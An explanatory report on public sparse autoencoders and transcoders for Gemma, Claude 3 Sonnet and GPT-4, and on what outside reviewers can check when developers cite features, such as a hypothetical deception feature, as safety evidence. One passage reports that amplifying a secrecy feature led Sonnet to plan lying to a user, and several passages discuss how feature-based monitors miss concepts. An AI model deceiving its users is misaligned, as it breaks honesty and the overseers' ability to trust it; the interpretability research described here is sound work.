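# Publicly released sparse autoencoders and transcoders: what outsiders can check with them

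## What a sparse dictionary is and how it is scored

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, a long vector of numbers that nobody can read directly. The auxiliary network rewrites this vector as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands or millions. Many of those features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Researchers call the trained network a dictionary. Since 2024, companies and academic groups have published large sets of dictionaries, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, for open-weight models, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. For closed models, developers have published little more than displays of selected features.

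Dictionaries matter for safety because developers can cite features as evidence. Suppose a company reports that one feature in its model activates when the model is about to deceive a user, and that this feature stayed inactive throughout testing. To check this, an outside reviewer has to ask whether the dictionary describes the model accurately, whether the feature tracks deception, and whether the model would use that feature if it did deceive someone. How much she can check depends on whether she has the dictionary, stored internal vectors from the model, or the weights, which are needed to run the model.

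### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them through a stack of layers. At any given layer the model has computed one vector for each token, and this vector is the activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions:

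x_mid = x_pre + (outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's neurons. Each block only adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector is a running total of the earlier blocks' outputs. Researchers call this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

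For years, most researchers thought individual neurons were nearly impossible to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron, in a one-layer model with 512 neurons, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's main explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to its own combination of neurons, so every neuron takes part in many features.

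Having too few neurons may not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on one kind only, the model predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that fires on two kinds.

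The case against neurons is weaker now than in 2023. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each neuron as two features, one for its positive and one for its negative values, and keeps only the strongest activations in a layer. It then tests how well the texts on which each unit fires can be distinguished. In Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features at the top of their activation range but noticeably worse over the full range. The case against neurons therefore still holds for weak and moderate activations.

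### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation x, turns it into a list of feature activations, and rebuilds x from that list. The technical report on Google DeepMind's second release, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, gives the usual form:

encoder: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

If x has n numbers, f(x) has M, with M much larger than n. Row i of the encoder matrix W_enc works as a detector for feature i. Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is that feature's direction, the vector the decoder adds, scaled by the feature's activation, whenever the feature is on. The function σ keeps most features at zero, and three versions of it are common:

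- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass unchanged and values below it become zero.

The training loss depends on the activation function. With ReLU it is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in the OpenAI paper *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that this penalty also shrinks every active feature toward zero. Their TopK networks need no penalty, because k fixes the number of active features in advance. JumpReLU networks use the penalty λ‖f(x)‖₀, which counts the active features whatever their size. Because this count changes in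 jumps, it has no useful gradient, and trainers use an approximate one instead.

For example, suppose the activation is x = (1, 2) and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each encoder row equals its feature's direction, and all biases are zero. The encoder's dot products are then 1, 2 and 2.2. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third feature, so the decoder returns 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The error vector is (−0.32, 0.24), and its squared length is 0.16. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.1 on every feature gives the same result.

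Plain ReLU leaves all three features on. The reconstruction is (2.32, 3.76), with a squared error of 4.84, because the third feature repeats what the first two cover. A bias of −2 on every feature would turn off the first two, but it would also cut the third from 2.2 to 0.2, and the error would still be 4.16. Training can correct some of this shrinkage with larger encoder weights, though the penalty works against it. TopK and JumpReLU avoid the problem by separating whether a feature is on from how strongly it is on.

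In the same example, the first two features alone would rebuild x exactly, while a single feature gives a good approximation. The choice between these two descriptions comes from the sparsity setting, not from anything in the model.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes a state of the model. A transcoder imitates a step of computation: it receives the input of an MLP block and has to predict the block's output. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as before, and Dunefsky and colleagues train it on

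‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The task is harder than an SAE's, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains. An SAE has its target in front of it and needs only a sparse code for it, while a transcoder never receives the target as input and must learn the nonlinear map that leads there. That paper compares the two methods on a model built so that every MLP output is a sparse sum of known vectors. The transcoder came out ahead on every metric and in every configuration, even though the correct decoder was within the SAE's reach.

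Transcoders make connections between features easy to compute. When an earlier feature feeds a later one directly through the residual stream, its contribution is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder row. Only the activation depends on the text, because the dot product comes from the dictionaries alone. Dunefsky and colleagues also multiply a feature's encoder row by the model's table of token embeddings, which shows which tokens would switch the feature on directly. This doesn't require running the model on any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", endings of mostly Polish surnames.

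Part of what an MLP block does is close to linear, and a plain transcoder spends features on imitating it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

A skip transcoder adds a linear path, W_skip, to a plain transcoder. On Pythia 160M, a small research model, with 32 features active per token, the SAE raised the model's loss by 1.10%, the plain transcoder by 1.23% and the skip transcoder by 0.73%. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE raised it by 1.60% and the skip transcoder by 0.53%. The drawback of the linear path is that whatever passes through it appears in no feature. Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work.

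A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLP blocks of a model together. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built at Anthropic, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) f(ℓ′)

One feature can then represent something that per-layer transcoders would repeat across many layers, which makes diagrams of the connections between features much smaller. However, this requires a separate decoder for every pair of layers, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the model's depth.

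### Scores for a whole dictionary

Four numbers appear in nearly every release. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄, with both errors averaged over many tokens:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

A ratio of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect. In the example above, if the average activation were (1, 1), guessing it would give a squared error of 1 on this token, so the token's ratio would be 0.16. Guessing (0, 0) instead would give a squared error of 5, so the ratio would be 0.16/5, or 0.032. The choice of baseline affects this ratio a good deal, and it affects the scores that measure behaviour even more.

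Those scores use the model's loss, the cross-entropy between its predictions and the actual next tokens. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the procedure. The researchers run the model normally on 1,000 held-out text sequences. They run it again with the activation at one layer replaced by zeros, and a third time with the activation replaced by the dictionary's reconstruction. From the three losses come two scores:

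loss increase = L_recon − L_clean

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_recon) / (L_zero − L_clean)

A dictionary that always outputs zeros gets 0% on the second score, and a perfect one gets 100% (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

Loss recovered makes dictionaries of the residual stream look better than they are, because it compares them with setting the whole stream to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. If the clean loss is 3.0, the zeroed loss 13.0 and the loss with the reconstruction 3.2, the dictionary recovers 98%, yet a rise of 0.2 can make a language model much worse. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2%. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The plain increase in loss is less misleading,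 though a reader still needs to know roughly what a given increase means for that model.

SAEs with similar FVU can also differ in how much they increase the model's loss. McDougall and colleagues found that FVU was roughly equal wherever in the model they trained their SAEs, but the loss increase was consistently higher for the residual stream than for MLP or attention outputs.

Good scores on all four measures do not guarantee useful features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations run on more than 200 SAEs, calls a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient. Its limiting case is a dictionary with unlimited entries, which could give every activation its own entry. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, yet it would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1.

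The scores differ in what a reviewer must hold to compute them.

| Measure | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Similarity of two features; direct links between transcoder features | The dictionary alone |
| L0 | The encoder and a sample of activations |
| FVU of an SAE | The whole dictionary and a sample of activations |
| FVU of a transcoder | The whole dictionary and matching pairs of MLP inputs and outputs |
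| How well a few features pick out a known concept | The dictionary and activations for texts with known labels |
| Loss increase | The running model, with the means to overwrite an activation |
| Loss recovered | The same, plus a run with the activation set to zero |
| Accuracy of a feature's label | Texts with the feature's recorded activations, and a language model as judge |

Stored activations can replace the model in five of these rows. Someone still has to run the model to produce them, and a reviewer who gets them from the developer relies on the developer's choice of texts.

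### What a feature dashboard contains

Most people see a feature through its dashboard, a page that collects what is known about it. The largest public collection is on Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin, where visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors. To build a dashboard, the operators run the model over a body of text, record the feature's activation on every token, and keep the passages where the activation is strongest. They also compute which next tokens the feature's direction makes more or less likely, and then have a language model write a label for the feature.

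Feature 20156 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 9B is a clear example of a dictionary feature. Neuronpedia lists two machine-written labels for it, "dashboard" and "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code". The tokens it promotes most are spellings of "dashboard", with scores up to 2.17. The tokens it suppresses, such as "wine" and "Bitter", have scores near −0.3 and no evident theme. Its density, the share of tokens on which it fires, is 0.003%. The page is based on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so the whole account of this feature comes from roughly a hundred places where it fired.

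Newer dashboards use more text. One for a feature in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model uses 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from chat data, or about 122 million tokens. The feature's label is about dashboards, but none of the ten tokens that Neuronpedia lists as most promoted is related to dashboards. The two halves of a dashboard can therefore suggest different meanings, which readers can't tell from the label alone.

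Labels take little work to produce. In one common method, the labelling model is given the 24 tokens around each of the points where the feature activates most strongly, along with the ten tokens the feature most promotes, and is asked for a label of a few words. The resulting labels on Neuronpedia range from clear ("browser developer tools") to unclear ("study what"). For one transcoder feature, the stored label is several hundred words of the labelling model's reasoning, which breaks off at "Let's reconsider" without reaching an answer.

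Researchers grade labels with a second test. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages on which a feature fires, four from each tenth of its activation range, and asked for a label explaining the feature. The same model then used the label to separate 50 new passages on which the feature fires from 50 on which it does not. For features from Gemma 2 2B, it was right 75.8% of the time with SAE features and 79.6% with skip transcoder features. Guessing would give about 50%.

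Anyone can study dashboards in bulk without running the model. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for instance, took its labels and stored passages from Neuronpedia's export archive. An archive doesn't show how a feature responds to a new sentence, but readers can test this live on Neuronpedia because it runs the open-weight models itself.

### Three kinds of claim

The company's report about its deception feature now separates into claims that need different evidence.

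The four scores settle whether the dictionary as a whole reconstructs well, on average, over some body of text. They provide little information about any one feature, because a feature that fires on three tokens in 100,000 hardly moves an average, and the text may contain no examples of deception. A dictionary can even score well without learned features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values did only modestly worse than fully trained ones when the researchers put the reconstructions into the model.

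A second claim is that a feature means what its label says. Testing this involves both specificity, whether the concept is usually present when the feature fires, and sensitivity, whether the feature usually fires when the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues measured both for a feature they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest. However, the feature did not fire on the common prefix "al-", where another feature fired instead.

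A label can score well even when the feature doesn't fire on much of the text the label describes. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scores well. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features with label scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the new passages written to activate them, although the way the passages began may explain this for three of the eight. Sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature fires on the text it should, is what matters for the deception feature, because the company's reassurance is that the feature stayed off, and a feature that misses most deception would stay off too.

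Neither a good reconstruction nor an accurate label shows that the model uses the feature. An SAE learns from activations without any information about what the model does with them, so Bricken and colleagues warn that its features could in principle reflect patterns in the text and have no role in the network. To test this, they set the Arabic feature to zero in the running model, and the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

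Transcoders seem closer to this third claim because they imitate computation, but they can reach the same result by a different route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes cross-layer transcoders trained on a toy logic model whose workings were known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matched the model's behaviour but not the steps that produced it. Common sparsity penalties rewarded this substitution. Ameisen and colleagues treat their own diagrams as hypotheses for the same reason, and test them by changing features in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When they suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98, as though the last digits had been 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, as though the last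 digits had been 6 and 6, but the model answered 91, so the diagram was only roughly right. Because Haiku is a closed model, nobody outside Anthropic could have run this test.

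## 2023 to mid-2024: feature displays for models nobody outside could run

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published their work on a one-layer model with an online feature browser, where anyone could look up a feature and read the texts that activated it. Theirs was a small research model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that it could, with dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Both companies also put features on public pages, but nobody outside could run either model or download its dictionary. Reviewers therefore had little evidence beyond those pages and the developers' own figures.

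### Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on residual stream activations from halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of 0.35 or less). Templeton and colleagues gave no figure for how much the reconstructions harmed Sonnet's predictions.

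The researchers called a feature dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that rule, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live features out of 34 million, only about four times as many as the middle one, though it was eight times the size. The count also depends on the sample, since a feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah of the same team put the number of features at 13 million. Outsiders could not tell which figure was right, because counting live features requires the dictionary's encoder and activations from millions of tokens.

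The number of live features limits which concepts get a feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues searched for features representing individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary had about an even chance of containing a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A reviewer who finds no feature for a dangerous concept therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept. The model may also express it through several broader features.

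The public pages showed example texts for each feature. Templeton and colleagues took the passages printed in the paper from the 20 that activated a feature most. Readers could click a feature's number to see a larger sample, drawn from evenly spaced bands of activation between zero and the feature's maximum. The texts came from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, and included none of the user-and-assistant conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Sonnet. The pages were therefore a weak guide to what a feature does while Claude is talking to someone. An appendix listed and briefly described 90 features that might matter for safety.

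Anthropic did not release the dictionaries or the weights. It also withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots, and displayed text with a simplified tokenizer, citing safety and competition.

One feature that the researchers studied closely shows how much this left out. The feature, from the smallest dictionary, fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python code. It fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme but not in an English sentence, so it wasn't just detecting typos. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the researchers raised the feature to three times its maximum while Sonnet read correct code, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they pushed it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Each of these steps required running Sonnet on new text, whereas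 a reader of the public page could check only whether the displayed passages contained errors.

Templeton and colleagues used the same method on features more obviously relevant to safety. When they raised a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, Sonnet's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a model needs a concept of lying to understand stories about liars. They also wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

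### Golden Gate Claude

Setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs is a form of steering. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. If feature i has direction d_i and activation f_i(x), and the researcher wants the value c instead, all of this comes down to one addition:

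x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

"Scaling Monosemanticity" fixed a feature's value at every token. Interesting results usually required values well outside the feature's normal range, but extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, made the model repeat one token endlessly. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its maximum, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

In the week of the paper, Anthropic opened a steered version of Sonnet to the public for 24 hours. Anthropic's post *Golden Gate Claude* gives some typical replies, including a suggestion to spend $10 on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. The blogger Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, reported asking for pelican names and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. He also got a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that included wiping away any fog before pouring the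 chocolate over the bridge.

The demonstration let outsiders choose the input themselves, which no feature page allowed. They could confirm that the effect also occurred on questions Anthropic had not picked. However, Anthropic had chosen the feature and the strength, and users could not see the feature's activation or the effect of any other feature. They also could not verify the mechanism. Anthropic stressed that it had changed the model's activations rather than adding a hidden instruction or fine-tuning the model, but a hidden instruction to mention the bridge could have produced similar replies.

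Such a demonstration also doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strengths, or that a dictionary was needed to find the direction. Templeton and colleagues had some evidence that the dictionary was needed. For each of seven concepts, they built a simpler steering vector by taking the average activations on a few texts with the concept and subtracting the average on a few texts without it. The simpler vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. The comparison was informal, since they tuned the strengths by hand, and they noted that simpler methods might do as well with more example texts.

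### GPT-4, June 2024

OpenAI's release followed on 6 June. Gao and colleagues trained the 16-million-feature dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the features were dead, which left about 15 million live ones. That was more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which was twice the size. The researchers attributed the low number of dead features mainly to starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead features to predict the live features' reconstruction error.

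OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced a paper, code, a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small and a feature viewer. GPT-2 small is an open-weight model, so outsiders could run it, apply the dictionaries and repeat the measurements. Neuronpedia now hosts one of the dictionaries, which has 131,072 features, and lists its settings. For GPT-4, OpenAI published only the viewer. Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that the viewer's homepage highlights some of the more interesting features.

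Outsiders' findings about GPT-2 small did not carry over to GPT-4. Gao and colleagues found that most features in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable even when they looked at randomly chosen activations, but in GPT-4 a large share of random activations did not fit a single clear meaning. They also cut the text into pieces of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. OpenAI added that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

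| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Equations and main settings | Equations, settings and code |
| Features | Example texts, with descriptions of selected features | Example texts in a viewer |
| Scores | L0, variance explained, share of dead features | Loss recovered, equivalent training compute, share of dead features |
| The model's dictionary | Withheld | Withheld |
| Dictionaries for an open-weight model | None | A full set for GPT-2 small |
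| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |
| Size of the model | Withheld | Withheld, with compute given as a fraction of GPT-4's |

### Why 98.2% and 10% can both be true

The GPT-4 dictionary's two scores, 98.2% of loss recovered and performance worth only 10% of GPT-4's training compute, describe the same increase in loss. If R is loss recovered, its definition can be rearranged to give

L_recon − L_clean = (1 − R) × (L_zero − L_clean)

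A score of 98.2% therefore means that the loss rose by 1.8% of the gap between the intact model's loss and the zeroed model's. The paper does not give the losses behind the two scores, so the figures here are invented but plausible. If the intact model's loss is 2.5 and the zeroed model's is 11.5, which is what a model would get by guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens, the gap is 9. The loss then rose by 1.8% of 9, or about 0.16.

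To judge whether 0.16 is a lot, one can ask how much training it takes to lower the loss by that amount. Researchers often describe the loss of a language model as a function of its training compute C:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here E is the part of the loss that training can't remove, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, cutting compute to a tenth multiplies the second term by 10^0.05, or about 1.12. If that term is 1.3 for the full model, the loss rises by 1.3 × 0.12, which is again about 0.16. That increase is only 1.8% of the gap of 9 between the full model's loss and the ruined model's, but it equals the effect of removing nine-tenths of the training compute. Most of the gap takes little compute to close, because even a tiny model soon learns which tokens are common and which tend to follow each other. Improvements near the bottom of the curve take far more compute, and they include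 much of what separates a strong model from a weak one.

The 10% figure is therefore the better guide to how much of GPT-4's ability the dictionary captured. Gao and colleagues ran out of compute while the largest dictionary was still improving, so the figure is not the best this method could do. But OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

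No outsider could recompute either score, because both require GPT-4's weights and the dictionary. The 10% figure also requires the curve L(C) for models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. OpenAI had a series of smaller models of this kind but did not release them, so even a reviewer with GPT-4's weights could not have checked this figure.

### A review from the public pages

A reviewer could still learn something from the displays. In June 2024, Robert Aizi went through Anthropic's pages in detail in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. Earlier that year, he had reported that his own SAEs found only 9 of 180 expected features in a model trained on the board game Othello. His main concern was whether a dictionary would reliably contain a particular feature that someone needs.

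Aizi began with the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 passages on which the feature fired, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match, and had plotted the ratings against activation strength. Strong activations nearly all concerned the bridge, but weak ones were far more common, so a typical passage on which the feature fired was rated irrelevant. Reading the graph by eye, Aizi estimated that the label fitted less than 10% of the feature's activations, and perhaps only 1%.

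The feature pages made this hard to notice because their samples came from evenly spaced bands of activation strength. Suppose a page shows ten passages from each of ten bands, and 90% of all activations fall in the lowest band. Then 90 of the 100 passages come from the upper bands, which hold only 10% of the activations. Aizi asked Anthropic to print each band's share of the activations next to it. This would have taken Anthropic little work and revealed nothing about the weights.

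Templeton and colleagues partly answered this in their paper by pointing out that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that setting the weakest ones to zero makes a feature more specific without much harm to the reconstruction. This explains why steering works, but the label is still unreliable for someone who wants to use the feature as an alarm. Aizi's example was a system that shuts down an AI whenever the "code error" feature fires. If any activation triggers a shutdown, the system will raise many false alarms, but a higher threshold will make it miss real errors. His figure of 10% is a rough estimate for one feature, but it is based on Anthropic's own ratings, and the gap is too large for a small misreading of the graph to change the conclusion.

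Anthropic had also withheld the information needed to calculate how large a dictionary is relative to its model. This ratio is the number of features divided by the width of the residual stream, which is the number of entries in each activation. Aizi had to guess the width. If Sonnet had the shape of GPT-3, the width was about 12,000 and the largest dictionary had 2,833 features per dimension. He then estimated an upper limit for the width. A prediction market put the larger Claude 3 Opus at one to two trillion parameters, so he assumed at most one trillion for Sonnet. With 96 layers of the standard design, this gives a width of at most about 30,000 and at least 1,133 features per dimension. The two answers differ by a factor of 2.5, and both assume that Anthropic had copied GPT-3's design.

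Aizi also questioned how Anthropic had interpreted one of its results. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, the most similar neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature, which they described as no strong correlation. Aizi simulated unrelated random numbers for 240,000 neurons and found that even the best match stayed below 0.02, so a correlation of 0.3 would be far above chance. The two readings are compatible. At a correlation of 0.3, the neuron accounts for only 9% of the feature's variance, so the feature is not a copy of the neuron. Some correlation is also expected, because the earlier neurons help to produce the activation from which the feature is computed.

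### The tally of safety features

Aizi based his main concern on the appendix of safety-related features, which has 90 entries, 22 of them from the 1-million-feature dictionary. He looked for a counterpart to each of the 22 among the listed features of the 34-million-feature dictionary and found 7. He matched "Discussion of biological weapons / warfare" with "Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons", for example, but found no match for "Political revolution" or "Traps or surprise attacks". Because so few reappeared in a much larger dictionary, he concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, and that whether they find an important one may depend on chance in training.

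The tally is too weak to support that conclusion. The appendix lists only 68 of the largest dictionary's roughly 12 million live features, so a counterpart counted as missing may be one that Anthropic's researchers didn't find or list. For example, all five entries in the section on situational awareness come from the small dictionary, so each was bound to count as missing unless another section listed a match. Those five make up a third of the 15 failures.

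Comparing short descriptions by eye adds uncertainty. Aizi counted "Villainous plots to take over the world" and "Expressions of desire to seize power" as a match, but found none for "Descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks", although the list includes "Contents of scam/spam emails". A more generous reader might count nine or ten matches, and a stricter one four or five. A concept can also be represented by one feature in one dictionary and several in another. Templeton and colleagues found that one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

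A much better test would compare the direction of each small-dictionary feature with every direction in the large dictionary, which is possible because all three dictionaries describe the same layer. This requires only the two decoders, not the model. Anthropic's interactive map showed some neighbouring features across the three dictionaries, but readers could not search all 34 million directions for the closest match. The tally is therefore best treated as a reason to run this comparison, which researchers later did on public dictionaries trained more than once.

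### The tests Aizi asked for

Aizi ended with four requests, addressed to Anthropic or any reader able to carry them out:

- Search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot how strongly the feature fires on it.
- Measure how often a token has at least one feature above a given percentage of its maximum, for every percentage from 0 to 100.
- Give Claude the labels of the strongest features on a token and see whether it can predict the token or the topic.
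- Check whether the "transit infrastructure" feature of the smallest dictionary reappears in the larger ones, and whether there is any way to guarantee that training will find a given feature.

The phrase search needs the dictionary's encoder and Sonnet's activations on the matching passages. Counting strongly active features needs the encoder and activations too, plus each feature's maximum. The prediction test needs a list of all the features active on each token, which the public pages did not provide because they were organised by feature. Somebody had to run Sonnet for all three, although a reviewer could have worked from stored activations and the encoder. Looking for the transit feature in the larger dictionaries requires only their decoders, but guaranteeing that a feature appears requires training new dictionaries on a large supply of Sonnet's activations.

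In July 2024 Anthropic researchers published a test similar to the first request but broader, and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens for relevance to each of the four concepts that the May paper had used as its main examples. The researchers kept the passages that scored at least 9 out of 10 and checked whether the concept's feature fired anywhere in them. There were too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to judge that feature. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most passages about their subjects. For example, the brain science feature did not fire on a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres, and the tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

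For tourist attractions, a different feature, which responded to the history of such places, did better and fired in every passage with a score of 9 or more. The researchers suggested that several features may cover a broad topic together, but this could not explain all the misses. Anyone could have read all of the public pages for these features without suspecting the misses, because a feature page shows only texts on which the feature fired.

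## August to October 2024: Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and a paper describing it followed in August. Anyone could download the SAEs and the models, so outsiders no longer depended on the passages a developer chose to display. They could run the model on their own text and see which features fired. In October, academics in Shanghai released Llama Scope, a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

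Most of the tests that Aizi had requested for Claude 3 Sonnet required running the model, and anyone with a suitable GPU could do them on Gemma 2. DeepMind also trained a series of dictionaries of increasing size at the same layer, on the same data. A reader can take a feature from a small dictionary and search every direction in a larger one for its counterpart, which Anthropic's pages did not allow.

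### Gemma Scope

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs on each layer's attention head outputs, MLP output and residual stream after the MLP block. They covered two of the Gemma 2 models completely and two others in part.

| Model | Coverage | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | All three parts of all 26 layers | 16,384 and 65,536 |
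| Gemma 2 9B, base | All three parts of all 42 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Residual stream after 3 of 46 layers | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Residual stream after 3 of 42 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 |

A base model is trained only to continue text, while the chat version is trained further to follow instructions. For a few residual stream layers of the 2B and 9B base models, the release includes SAEs of other sizes, with up to about a million features. These combinations total 431 SAEs with about 34 million features, although Lieberum and colleagues expect many features to overlap. Most combinations come in several versions with different L0, so the release contains more than 2,000 SAEs in all. It also includes one set of transcoders, for the MLP blocks of the 2B model.

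Few outside groups could have paid for Gemma Scope. The project used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. DeepMind trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens. It released the dictionaries under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits reuse with attribution, including for commercial purposes. The Gemma 2 models are covered by Google's own licence.

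Lieberum and colleagues reported most of their scores as plots of the increase in loss against L0. At a given L0, the loss rose most when they replaced the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction. Their explanation is that a single block's output is usually only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in that output changes little, whereas an error in the stream itself reaches every later layer.

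Lieberum and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries trained on the base model work on the chat model. They generated 1,024 replies with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and replaced its activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions. The base model's dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model did. The gap in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was larger. They suggest that chat training mostly reweights existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, a reviewer who looks only at the loss could miss the features that distinguish a chat model from its base, possibly including those that concern her most.

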